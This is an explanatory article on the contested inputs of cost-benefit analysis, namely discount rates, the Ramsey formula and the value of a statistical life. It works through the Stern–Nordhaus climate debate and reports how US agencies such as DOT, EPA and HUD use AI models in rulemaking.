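# Discount rates, the value of a statistical life and other contested values in AI-generated cost-benefit analysis

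## How a cost-benefit analysis works, and which inputs cannot be verified

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging a policy by expressing its gains and losses in money, as far as possible, and comparing them. A policy passes if its gains exceed its losses. Governments use the method to decide on dams, roads, safety standards and limits on pollution. Treasuries and regulators publish guidelines, which usually include default values that analysts must use unless they can justify others.

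Most of the numbers in an analysis describe facts about the world, such as the price of concrete, how often a river floods, or how many people breathe a pollutant. But no measurement can fully settle two of the most influential, the discount rate and the value of a statistical life (VSL). The discount rate sets how much a future gain or loss counts relative to one today. The VSL sets how much money a small cut in the risk of death is worth. Economists have argued about both for decades, and the values chosen can decide whether a policy passes.

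This old argument now also applies to analyses made with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In an AI-generated cost-benefit analysis, a model chooses inputs, builds the calculation or writes the conclusion, and a reader may see a total stated with confidence without noticing that it depends on a contested value. Working through a small analysis by hand is the easiest way to see where such values enter.

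### From a list of effects to one number

An analyst starts by listing what a policy would change, compared with a baseline without it. Suppose a town is considering a flood wall that would cost $10 million to build this year. The town expects the wall to prevent $1 million of flood damage in each of the following 20 years. A fuller list would also include the lost view of the river, some harm to fish, and fewer drownings.

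Then the analyst converts the effects into money. Construction has a market price, and repair bills give a fair idea of flood damage. The view, the fish and the drownings have no price, so the analyst must either estimate one or leave them out. The Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution rules* (2026) that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will stop putting a money value on the health gains from rules on fine particles and ozone, but will go on estimating what those rules cost industry. An agency spokeswoman said this did not mean ignoring the health effects, but without a money value they add nothing to the total.

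The third step is discounting, which converts future money into its equivalent today. Ackerman (2007), in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, explains it with a loan. At 3% interest, borrowing £100 today means repaying £103 in a year, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. These rates exclude inflation; money is still worth more now because it can earn a return in the meantime or go to people who need it more.

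Finally the analyst adds everything up. The result is the net present value (NPV), which is discounted benefits minus discounted costs:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and the sum runs from this year (t = 0) to the last year in which the policy has effects. The policy passes if the sum is above zero.

The flood wall avoids $20 million of damage over 20 years, before discounting. Changing only the discount rate can change whether the wall is worth building. At 3%, the benefits are worth about $14.9 million today, so the NPV is $4.9 million. At 7%, they are worth $10.6 million, and the NPV is only $0.6 million. At 10%, they are worth $8.5 million, which is less than the wall costs, so the town should not build it.

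Twenty years is a short horizon for this sort of problem. The discount rate matters far more over a century because discounting compounds. The table gives the present value of $1 million of damage at three rates.

| Damage occurs in | At 1.4% | At 3.5% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $870,000 | $709,000 | $614,000 |
| 50 years | $499,000 | $179,000 | $87,000 |
| 100 years | $249,000 | $32,000 | $7,600 |

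A government using a discount rate of 5% would refuse to spend even $10,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage a hundred years from now, but at 1.4% it would spend $200,000. Both rates come from a dispute over climate policy. The British economist Nicholas Stern used 1.4% in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the UK government, and the American economist William Nordhaus, one of his main critics, wanted to start at about 5%.

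The 3.5% in the middle column was the rate in the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising policies, at the time of that dispute. The table keeps this rate constant, but the Green Book lowered it in stages, to 2.5% after 75 years and 1% after 300. Ackerman doubts that these later steps make as much difference as they seem to, because the first few decades at a high rate have already removed most of the value.

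### What goes into a discount rate

Economists often build the discount rate from smaller parts with a formula named after the English mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The last term, g, is the growth rate of consumption per person. If it is positive, people in the future will be richer than people now.

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 0, an extra dollar does the same good whoever receives it. If η is 1, it does half as much good for someone twice as rich, so a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much good for someone twice as rich. The term ηg is therefore the part of the discount rate that comes from expecting our descendants to be richer and to need the money less.

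The remaining term, δ (delta), is the pure rate of time preference. It gives future wellbeing less weight only because that wellbeing comes later. If every generation were equally rich, g would be zero and δ would be the whole discount rate. A δ of zero gives the wellbeing of someone born in 2100 the same weight as that of someone alive today.

The formula comes from multiplying two markdowns. Wellbeing next year counts 1/(1 + δ) as much as wellbeing now. An extra dollar next year also produces only 1/(1 + g)^η as much wellbeing as one now, because its owner will be richer. For small percentages, the combined markdown is very close to δ + ηg per year.

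Stern's figures, a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and a g of 1.3%, give a discount rate of 1.4%. After a century of growth at 1.3%, people are about 3.6 times as rich, so with η at 1 an extra dollar is worth about 27 cents to them in today's terms. The δ of 0.1% reduces that by roughly a tenth over the century, to 25 cents, which corresponds to the $249,000 in the table. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the assumption that our descendants will be richer, and the small remainder comes from their distance in time.

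If consumption falls instead of growing as assumed, g is negative and r can drop below zero, which makes £100 of benefit in the future worth more than £100 now. Ackerman credits the economist Partha Dasgupta with raising this possibility. The simple formula also treats each generation as one person with the average income, but the farmer whose land floods in 2126 may be far less than 3.6 times as rich as the taxpayer who could have prevented the flood.

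Instead of building the discount rate up from δ and η, an analyst can start with the return that investments earn in markets and choose δ and η to match it. Nordhaus did this, and needed a δ as high as 3% to reach the rate he started with.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they spend $10 million in total and, on average, one fewer of them dies. The VSL in this group is $10 million.

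The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. The people in the group have traded a little money against a little risk, as people do when they buy a safer car or take a dangerous job for higher pay. They have not put a price on a known person's life, and none of them would accept certain death for $10 million. The life is called "statistical" because no one can tell, before or afterwards, which of the 100,000 people was saved.

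Suppose the flood wall also lowers the yearly risk of drowning by 1 in 100,000 for each of 20,000 residents. On average, that prevents one death every five years. At a VSL of $10 million, this benefit is worth $2 million a year, twice the value of the property damage the wall prevents. Including it raises the wall's NPV at a 10% discount rate from below zero to about $15.5 million, which changes the recommendation from not building to building.

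### Which inputs an outcome could score

It is useful to ask of any input what observation would show it to be wrong. An empirical parameter describes the world and could in principle be measured, so some observation could show it to be wrong. The builder's invoice will show whether the $10 million cost estimate was right. The damage avoided is harder to check, because no one can observe the same town without its wall, but hydrologists can compare the predicted floods with the floods that occur.

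A normative parameter expresses a judgement about what matters, and later observation cannot show it to be right or wrong. The clearest example is δ. Two analysts might agree on every fact about a climate policy, including the damage forecast and growth of 1.3%, and both set η at 1, but one sets δ at 0.1% and the other at 3%. Preventing $1 million of damage in a century is then worth about $249,000 today to the first analyst and about $15,000 to the second. Even if every forecast proves exactly right, they can still disagree about whether a $100,000 measure to prevent that damage was worth the money.

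Savings data are evidence of how people weigh the future in their own decisions, but they cannot show that a government should weigh it the same way for everyone, including people not yet born. Many economists infer from how much people save that δ, the rate of pure time preference, must be above zero, because if we cared about every later generation as much as our own, we would save far more. Applying that inference to government policy requires a further premise, and whether that premise is sensible is a large part of what divides Stern's supporters from Nordhaus's.

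Other inputs can be only partly verified. Growth forecasts are very uncertain over a century, and the policy itself may change growth, since severe warming could slow the economy. But people can eventually check the forecasts against actual growth. The parameter η can represent either how strongly people dislike risk or swings in their own income, which researchers can study, or how much more a society ought to care about a dollar for the poor than a dollar for the rich.

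The VSL is measured, but how to use it is a judgement. If a second group of 100,000 people, with lower incomes, would pay only $40 each for the same cut in risk, their VSL is $4 million. If the survey or wage data are good, that difference is real, but better data would not settle whether a regulator should therefore spend less to protect them. An analyst makes a judgement on that question either by giving both groups one average figure or by using the lower figure for the second group.

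The same split affects how anyone could test an AI model on this work. Testers can eventually compare its cost estimates and growth forecasts with outcomes and build up a record of its accuracy. They can compare its choice of δ only with other answers, such as an official default or the average view of economists, so a match shows only that the model agrees with that source.

### Where AI has entered official work

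US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of their major rules, and some now use AI to help write rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, according to meeting notes. He wanted to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule.

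In the demonstration, Gemini produced something resembling a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the actual regulatory text seemed to be missing. Another staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published. None of this directly concerns discount rates or the VSL. But the presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into rule preambles as "word salad", and an agency uses the preamble to give its reasons and usually to summarise costs and benefits.

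Other documented uses mostly involve reading. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to Lee (2026) in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has gone further and reported a tool that can pick out regulations to rescind and draft the documents. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) describes critics' worry that such tools will make decisions harder to explain and defend.

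EPA's plans for AI go further than its current use. Its October 2025 strategy named 18 current uses and proposed others, such as screening scientific studies for quality. In *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026), lawyers at Greenberg Traurig reviewed the agency's list of 82 items and judged adoption "much more aspirational than real". Many entries are scheduling aids and helpdesk assistants. One regional office is piloting a tool that summarises public comments and drafts replies. Another tool, already in use, ranks scientific papers for the review of national air quality standards. This tool could affect a cost-benefit analysis, because the studies that reviewers read first may shape their estimate of how many deaths cleaner air prevents. But that estimate is an empirical input, which other researchers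 can check.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has come closest to having AI weigh costs against benefits. Its tool, SweetREX, came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and runs mainly on Gemini. The tool has reviewed more than a thousand sections of HUD regulations, according to *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment by two writers from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of the project. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and staff instructions released through a freedom-of-information request, lists nine grounds for flagging a regulation. One is that its costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits". This is a cost-benefit test, but it involves no discount rate, VSL or calculation. The slide on the model's inputs lists legal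 texts but no data on costs or benefits, so the model would presumably have to rely on its training to weigh them.

The slides also promise that agency staff "make all the decisions". But the instructions treat deletion as the default. They ask reviewers to write three or four sentences to keep a section that the tool would delete, but only about one to delete a section that the tool would keep. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that it was unclear whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations.

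None of these accounts shows an agency letting a model choose a discount rate or a VSL, but that does not prove it hasn't happened. The definition in EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* is broad enough to cover a model used this way, but some of the 82 items are not public. According to one HUD slide, reviewers would get a "basic economic impact" with each analysis and a "complex economic impact" within a month or so, but the slide did not specify whose values would go into it.

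## The discount rate as an ethical choice

The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, called for deep and early cuts in emissions. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured small and gradual ones. Much of the difference came from the discount rate of 1.4% used by Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. He defended the rate on moral grounds and did not try to match it to the return on investments.

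### What "now and forever" means

Stern's team estimated that without new policies to cut emissions, climate change would reduce consumption by 5%, counting only effects with a market price. Adding a rough value for harm to health and nature raised the loss to 11%, and assuming that the climate reacts more strongly to greenhouse gases raised it to more than 14%. Because the harm will fall most heavily on poor countries, Stern thought the full figure could reach 20%. He argued that governments could prevent most of the damage by holding greenhouse gases at 500 to 550 parts per million of CO2 equivalent, which would cost about 1% of world output.

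Stern described the loss as 5% to 20% "now and forever". The percentages come from the balanced growth equivalent, a measure that converts a loss that varies over centuries into one constant loss that starts today. They are easy to misread as a forecast that the world would soon be that much poorer. Yohe (2010), an economist who took part in the debate, complained in a review of Stern's later book *The Global Deal* that people had "widely and wildly" misquoted the results. The idea behind the measure goes back to a 1972 paper by James Mirrlees and Stern.

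The calculation starts with a model run that projects consumption per person in each future year, after climate damage. The analyst converts each year's consumption into wellbeing using η, discounts it for its date using δ, and adds up the years. Stern's team did this for many runs with different assumptions about the climate and averaged the totals. They then found the starting level of consumption that, growing at a constant rate, would give that average, and repeated the calculation for a world without climate change. The reported loss is the percentage gap between the two starting levels.

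With η at 1, and ignoring uncertainty, the whole procedure reduces to one line:

ln(1 − L) = Σ wₜ ln(1 − dₜ)

Here L is the reported loss and dₜ is the share of consumption lost to climate change in year t. The weight wₜ is that year's share of the total weight, and it shrinks at rate δ each year. Growth does not appear in the formula because, when η is 1, losing 1% of your income hurts equally whether you are rich or poor.

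Suppose climate change did no harm for 100 years and then cut consumption by 10% forever. At Stern's δ of 0.1%, the formula gives a loss of 9.1% "now and forever", although hardly anyone alive today would lose anything. At a δ of 1.5%, it gives 2.3%. The results differ so much because at 1.5% half of the total weight falls on the next 47 years, while at 0.1% half falls on people living more than 690 years from now.

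### Impartiality between generations

Stern's δ covers only the chance that a natural or man-made disaster will wipe out humanity, which makes wellbeing in the far future slightly less than certain. Stern put that chance at 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. Ackerman calls the annual figure arbitrary. In *Climate Economics*, a survey of the debate that followed the Review, Heal (2008) accepts the principle but thinks the real risk over the next two centuries is small enough to ignore, so he would set δ at zero.

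Stern's δ contains both a guess about the world and a moral judgement. The 0.1% is a guess at the risk of extinction, and better evidence on asteroids, wars or epidemics could improve it. The moral judgement is that only this risk justifies giving later people less weight, and such evidence has no bearing on that judgement.

The argument for the judgement is that a person's date of birth, like where they live or who their parents were, is an accident that does not change how much their suffering matters. So a government should count two equally well-off people equally, even if one is born 200 years after the other. Heal calls δ "the rate of intergenerational discrimination" and compares a positive δ to valuing the wellbeing of people in Asia differently from that of people in Africa. Stern's own example was that at a δ of 1.5%, the UK Treasury's figure at the time, you are telling your grandchildren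 that their lives and incomes matter half as much as yours because they live 50 years after you.

The argument is much older than climate economics. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He allowed one exception, because we are less certain how our actions will affect later people, or whether there will be any. Stern's 0.1% is a version of that exception. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, after whom economists named the discounting formula, called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The economist Roy Harrod held a similar view.

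The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, writing a few years before Ramsey, thought people discount because they see future pleasures on a reduced scale, as if through a faulty telescope. He considered this an error, and a reason for governments to protect the future against it. His view matters for the later dispute because, if impatience is a mistake, evidence that people are impatient does not justify a government being impatient too. Two 1992 books applied the idea to climate policy. The philosopher John Broome defended a δ of zero in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, and the economist William Cline used one in his cost-benefit analysis of cutting emissions.

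Heal admits that his view is "an ethical judgment not a theorem" and that nobody has to agree. But he says he has never seen a convincing reason for counting future people less only because they are in the future.

### A δ near zero is not a discount rate near zero

Reports of the Review often mixed up δ and r. After the economist Hal Varian wrote about it in the New York Times, another economist, John Quiggin, pointed out on his blog that the article described Stern's method correctly in one place but elsewhere implied that Stern hardly discounted future money at all. According to Quiggin, his emails with Varian showed that most of the errors came from editors trying to simplify the text. Inconsistent terminology makes the confusion worse, since Nordhaus's 2006 paper on the Review uses "the social discount rate" for δ, while other economists use it for r.

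At a discount rate of 0.1%, preventing $1 million of damage a century from now would be worth $905,000 today, compared with $249,000 at the 1.4% that Stern used. Heal notes that the discount rate stays above zero even when δ is zero, as long as consumption is growing.

Quiggin explains that with η at 1, people today should give up 1% of their income only if that raises later incomes by at least 1%. He took world income per person to be about $7,000 now and $100,000 in 2100, so giving up $70 today is justified only if it brings people in 2100 at least $1,000 each, a return of nearly 3% a year. This is higher than Stern's 1.4% because Quiggin's income figures imply much faster growth than the 1.3% in Ackerman's account of the Review. Much of Stern's discount rate therefore depends on a growth forecast.

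One of Quiggin's readers objected that Stern did use a δ of 0.1% in his cost-benefit calculations, and that this obviously explained most of the 20% loss. He was right that δ strongly affects the result, as the example of the delayed 10% loss shows, but it doesn't follow that Stern valued a dollar in 2106 almost as highly as a dollar in 2006.

### Duties to those near us

Most people believe parents should do more for their own children than for strangers. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticised Stern for leaving such beliefs out. They point to agent-relative ethics, a group of views on which what you owe to people depends partly on your relationship to them. They argue that these views have a respectable history going back to David Hume and probably match public attitudes around the world better than strict impartiality does. On such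 a view, it is reasonable to give less weight to the wellbeing of distant generations.

This is a serious objection, because governments are partial too. They spend far more on their own citizens than on equally needy people abroad, and few voters think this is wrong. Heal finds it strange to discriminate by date when we don't openly discriminate by nationality, but this spending does discriminate by nationality, even if governments' formulas don't.

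A constant δ is a poor model of partiality toward people close to us. At 1.5%, someone living 450 years from now counts about 1/800 as much as someone alive today, and someone living 500 years from now about 1/1,700 as much. The second person counts about half as much as the first, although both are strangers to us. If closeness is what matters, the weight should fall quickly over the first few generations and then level off. Partiality also applies to distance in space, so an analyst who uses it to justify a positive δ should also explain how much weight a Bangladeshi farmer gets in a British analysis today.

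The objection therefore gives some support to a δ above zero but doesn't favour 1.5% or any other constant rate. How far it should guide policy also depends on whether officials act as agents of the present public or as trustees for everyone the policy affects. Stern assumed, without much argument, that they are trustees.

### Whether η = 1 does enough for the poor

Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's near-zero δ but objected to his η of 1, which makes a 1% rise in income worth the same to a billionaire as to a labourer. According to Ackerman, Dasgupta thinks anyone who cares about inequality should reject this valuation, and he suggests an η between 2 and 4.

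One of Quiggin's readers made the same point. A 1% loss means not buying a new iPod for someone earning $20,000 a year, but going without food for several days for someone living on $200 a year. Treating the two losses as equal seems wrong to most people, including many who admire the rest of Stern's argument.

With growth at 1.3% and δ at 0.1%, raising η has a dramatic effect:

| η | Worth of an extra dollar to someone ten times as rich | Discount rate | Worth today of preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years |
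|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| 2 | 1 cent | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 cent | 4.0% | $20,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 cent | 5.3% | $5,700 |

An economist who counts every generation equally but uses the top of Dasgupta's range for inequality aversion gets a higher discount rate than the 5% or so with which Nordhaus started. Caring more about the poor then leads to doing less for the future, because the calculation assumes that our descendants will be richer than we are.

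Stern replied that few people who propose such values accept what they imply for today. As the table shows, an η of 4 makes an extra dollar worth 10,000 times as much to someone who is ten times poorer. A government should then take $100 from the richer person as long as more than one cent of it reaches the poorer one. At an η of 1, more than $10 would have to arrive. Stern said that if Dasgupta's values were right, very radical redistribution from rich to poor should be high on the political agenda now.

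This reply tests for consistency, and Dasgupta seems to pass. Ackerman reads him as favouring substantial redistribution within the present generation and as hinting that Stern cares too little about poverty today. The reply is a stronger objection to a government that uses a high η to justify delaying emissions cuts but ignores it when setting taxes and foreign aid.

Raising η doesn't always weaken the case for action. If consumption per person fell by 0.5% a year, preventing $1 million of damage in a century would be worth about $1.5 million today at an η of 1, and about $6.8 million at an η of 4. Yohe points out that η also measures aversion to risk. A higher η gives more weight to the worst climate outcomes and to harm that falls on the poor, so it can raise the estimated damage as well as the discount rate. He thinks this extra weight could bring more conservative damage estimates much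 closer to Stern's.

### Paying for people who will be richer

Many critics asked why people today should make sacrifices for descendants who will be several times as rich. In the comments on Quiggin's post, the economist Richard Tol argued that if future people belong to our society, and most societies redistribute from rich to poor, then the rich of the future should subsidise the poor of today. He concluded that the discount rate should be higher.

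Stern's discount rate already allows for future people being richer, since nearly all of it comes from expected growth. Anyone who wants a larger allowance needs a higher η, with the consequences Stern pointed out, or a more optimistic growth forecast. Average income is also a poor guide to the incomes of those who pay and those who gain. In a country where people now live on $2,000 a year, a century of growth at 1.3% would raise average income to about $7,300, still far below a British taxpayer's income today. If the damage falls mainly on such countries, much of the money spent on preventing it would come from richer people now and benefit poorer people later.

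Heal also points out that the simple formula treats consumption as one good, when people depend on clean water, fertile land and a stable climate as well as manufactured goods. Each of these has its own discount rate. If manufactured goods become more plentiful while nature shrinks, the rate for manufactured goods can be positive while the rate for nature is negative, so future losses of nature count for more than present ones. The gap between the two rates depends on how well manufactured goods can replace what nature provides. Heal doubts that they can once the losses reach food and water. He also cites the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler, who argued that past growth figures are too high because they leave out the natural resources that countries used up.

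One of Quiggin's readers challenged the idea that wealth can make up for damage. He wrote that you can't take somebody's kidney and then say it is fine because you paid them a million dollars. Future generations might have preferred a better climate to higher consumption, and we can't ask them.

Cutting emissions may also not require one generation to sacrifice for another. Heal credits the economist Duncan Foley with observing that greenhouse gas emissions are a huge cost that polluters impose on others without paying for it. Correcting this market failure should produce gains large enough to compensate everyone who loses. For example, the present generation could cut emissions but leave its descendants somewhat more public debt, so that both end up better off. This works only if governments arrange the compensation, which Heal treats as an unsolved problem of institutional design.

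### How Stern answered, and what he conceded

Stern's team published a sensitivity analysis as a postscript almost immediately after the Review. In Ackerman's summary, the base case is a loss of 10.9% of consumption. Raising δ to 1.5% cuts the loss to 3.3%, and raising η to 2 cuts it to 3.4%. Either change removes more than two thirds of the estimated damage. The remaining loss still exceeds the cost of prevention, which Stern put at about 1%, and Ackerman concludes that the case for action holds.

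That conclusion is slightly overstated. Prevention would avoid most of the damage but not all of it, so the margin is narrower than the gap between 3.3% and 1%. The figures also come from changing one parameter at a time. A critic who believes in both a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 would change both together, which would make the loss smaller still. However, some of the factual assumptions could make the damage much larger. When Stern's team assumed that damage rises more steeply with temperature, by setting the exponent in the damage formula at 3, the loss rose to 34.2%.

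In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), Stern and members of his team also replied that critics were focusing on the wrong part of the Review. They argued that the case for action rests first on a detailed account of physical effects such as floods, droughts and rising seas. The single damage figure comes from what they called "grossly simplistic" modelling over centuries. This is a reasonable description of how they built the Review, but showing that benefits exceed costs requires adding up the benefits, and the total depends heavily on δ and η.

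Stern was more willing to discuss η than δ. Ackerman, writing in 2007, describes him as open to a higher η, though not one as high as Dasgupta wanted. Stern did not adopt a new central value for some time, however, and Yohe wrote in 2010 that the criticism had not moved him from an η of 1. Stern also remained certain about his δ. When critics cited the time preferences that people show in their own decisions, he answered that this behaviour was irrelevant to a global problem lasting centuries.

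Yohe reports that Stern justified applying his low rate to climate change alone by saying that no other problem reaches so widely across countries and generations. Tol had already argued that if the discount rate should be low for climate change, it should be low for everything. The principle of impartiality behind Stern's low rate supports Tol. If a child born in 2100 counts as much as one born today, that is also true when a government decides on a flood wall or a pension system. Climate change differs from these in scale and in how much of its damage is irreversible. Those are reasons to spend more on preventing it, but not to give the same child less weight in other decisions.

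In *The Global Deal* (2009), Stern relied less on damage totals. He called the social cost of carbon, the discounted damage from one more ton of emissions, "a very weak and unreliable peg for policy". As one alternative, he asked how much of its income the world should pay, perhaps 2% or 3%, to cut the chance of severe warming from about 50% to 3%. People can answer this question without a formula or an explicit δ, but they still have to decide how much future people count, because most of those whom the warming would hurt are not yet born.

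## The discount rate as a market fact

Stern chose his discount rate by asking how much future people ought to count. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had worked on climate policy since the 1970s, instead began by asking what else the same money could do. He published his response to the *Stern Review* within weeks of its release. He later shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for bringing climate change into models of long-run growth.

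### What the money could earn elsewhere

Suppose a measure costing $100,000 today would prevent $1 million of climate damage in a century. If capital earns 5% a year after inflation, the same $100,000 in ordinary investments would grow to about $13 million by then. People in 2126 could pay for the damage and keep $12 million, so on this view the measure is a bad deal for the people its supporters want to help. This view treats the discount rate as the return that a climate investment has to beat, not as an expression of how much anyone cares about future people.

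Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, used this to argue for a "climate-policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts now and much deeper ones later. He argued that the best returns today come from investing in machinery, education and research, including research on low-carbon technology, and that moving money into faster cuts becomes efficient as societies grow richer. He still agreed that the world needed a higher price on carbon, and he called the Review's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size".

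The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduced the dispute to a single swap, in which the world gives up 1% of its income now to avoid losing 5% of its income in a century:

benefit ÷ cost = 5 × e^(100 × (g − r))

Growth (g) makes the 5% a larger sum, and the discount rate (r) reduces its present value. With Stern's growth of 1.3% and discount rate of 1.4%, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. Weitzman guessed that most economists would set δ at 2%, g at 2% and η at 2, which makes r 6%. The benefit is then a tenth of the cost, although the forecast of climate damage has not changed.

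### Three runs of one model

Nordhaus tested his diagnosis with DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which he had developed in the early 1990s. The model links population, technology, emissions, warming and damage. It finds the path of investment and emissions cuts that maximizes total discounted wellbeing. It also calculates the optimal carbon price, at which the cost of cutting one more ton equals the damage that ton would do.

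In the standard version, η is 1, and δ starts at 3% and falls to about 1% over 300 years. Nordhaus had originally set η at 1 because his software could not solve the model with other values. He then needed a δ of 3% to match observed growth, saving and returns on capital. By 2006 the software had improved, so he could vary both.

| Calculation | δ | η | Carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon | Per ton of CO2 |
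|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, standard settings | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17.12 | $4.70 |
| DICE, only δ changed | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | $43 |
| DICE, δ changed and η refitted to market data | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 | $5.30 |
| *Stern Review* | 0.1% | 1 | $311 | $85 |

With the standard settings, the model's emissions cuts are 6% in 2005, 14% in 2050 and 25% in 2100, and the world warms by about 1.8°C over the century. Changing only δ multiplies the carbon price by nine and raises the cut to 50% by 2015.

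The low δ was the largest cause of the disagreement that Nordhaus could isolate, but $159 is still only about half of the Review's $311. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between DICE and PAGE, the model Stern's team used. Nordhaus said he could not separate them, and that results become extremely sensitive to every parameter when δ is near zero. He had also complained that Stern's team chose high damage estimates, allowed for catastrophes and adjusted for inequality between countries.

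In the third calculation, Nordhaus kept δ at 0.1% and raised η until the model matched market data again. The carbon price fell back almost to its original level. A planner who gives every generation nearly equal weight can therefore arrive at Nordhaus's policy if they are also averse enough to inequality. Dasgupta held roughly this combination of views. Nordhaus revised his diagnosis accordingly. In 2006 he had written that the Review's conclusions depended decisively on a near-zero δ, but the journal version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2007), attributes them to that δ "combined with a specific utility function", meaning an η of 1.

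### One return, two unknowns

The algebra behind the third run is short. Nordhaus took a return on capital of 5% and growth of 2%, and ignored population growth. The Ramsey equation then becomes 5 = δ + 2η. If δ is 0, η must be 2.5. If δ is 3%, η must be 1. A δ of 1% with an η of 2 fits equally well, as do endless other pairs. (DICE needed 2.25 instead of 2.5 because its population grows and its consumption does not grow at a constant rate.)

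The market return rules out some pairs of δ and η. Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1 would give 2.1% at this growth rate, far below 5%. But the return alone cannot determine both values, so an analyst who takes r from the market still has to decide how much later generations count.

That decision makes no difference while growth stays at 2%. It matters a great deal if growth slows, which severe warming could cause:

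| Growth per person | Discount rate with δ = 0, η = 2.5 | Discount rate with δ = 3%, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| −1% | −2.5% | 2% |

Two analysts who use the same discount rate under ordinary growth can disagree widely if growth stops. With no growth, preventing $1 million of damage in a century is worth $1 million today to an analyst who then discounts at 0%, and about $52,000 to one who discounts at 3%.

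Weitzman tried to solve this by adding a second observation, using both the return on safe government debt and the higher average return on shares. In the standard theory, the gap between the two returns equals ησ², where σ is the spread of uncertain growth. The gap is about 6 percentage points and σ is about 2%, so η has to be 150. With a safe return of about 1%, the theory then implies that δ is 151% a year. No one believes either number. If η were 150, even a tiny rise in income would make an extra dollar almost worthless. Economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle, and Weitzman concluded that the hope of inferring δ and η from market behaviour was a "fantasy".

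Theory and data constrain δ and η so loosely that analysts can also choose them to get a result they want. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) describes two DICE scenarios of this kind. One sets δ at 0.35% and η at 0.35, and the other sets both at 0.12, solely so that the model will meet the Paris Agreement's temperature targets. The paper warns that these values may make no economic sense, but an analysis that reported only the resulting carbon price would omit that warning.

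### Judging δ by what follows from it

Nordhaus also made an argument that needs no market data. He borrowed it from Tjalling Koopmans, a pioneer of growth theory, who warned in 1965 against choosing a δ before knowing what the alternatives imply.

Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate system that would cost the world 0.01% of its output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, under Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it, a result he called "completely absurd".

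The result comes from adding up the losses forever. When η is 1, only δ discounts a future percentage loss. At a δ of 0.1%, a loss of 0.01% of consumption every year forever is worth about 1,000 times one year's loss, or 10% of one year's consumption. If the loss begins two centuries from now, the figure falls by less than a fifth, to about 8%. This calculation assumes a constant population, and a growing one would raise the figure, which may be why Nordhaus's is higher.

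Nordhaus saw the same mechanism in the Review's headline numbers. In one high-damage scenario, the average loss is under 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, yet the loss "now and forever" comes to 14.4%. Most of that total comes from centuries that no economic model can describe with any confidence. A low δ also makes present decisions very sensitive to remote possibilities. If the wrinkle had a 10% chance of happening, removing the risk would still be worth about $1 trillion today, and nearly as much if the damage began in 2400. Nordhaus worried that generals who reasoned this way might start a war now because a rival might get nuclear weapons in a century.

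The wrinkle is itself an ethical argument, because it persuades only readers who find the payment absurd. A defender of Stern could answer that the loss is tiny in any one year but never ends. About nine tenths of its calculated value comes from after 2300, and if the wrinkle lasted only a century, the same calculation would justify paying about 0.8% of a year's consumption instead of 8%. On this view, the implausible part is the certainty that anything will last forever. That reply defends the moral principle, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to estimate costs and benefits in the year 2500.

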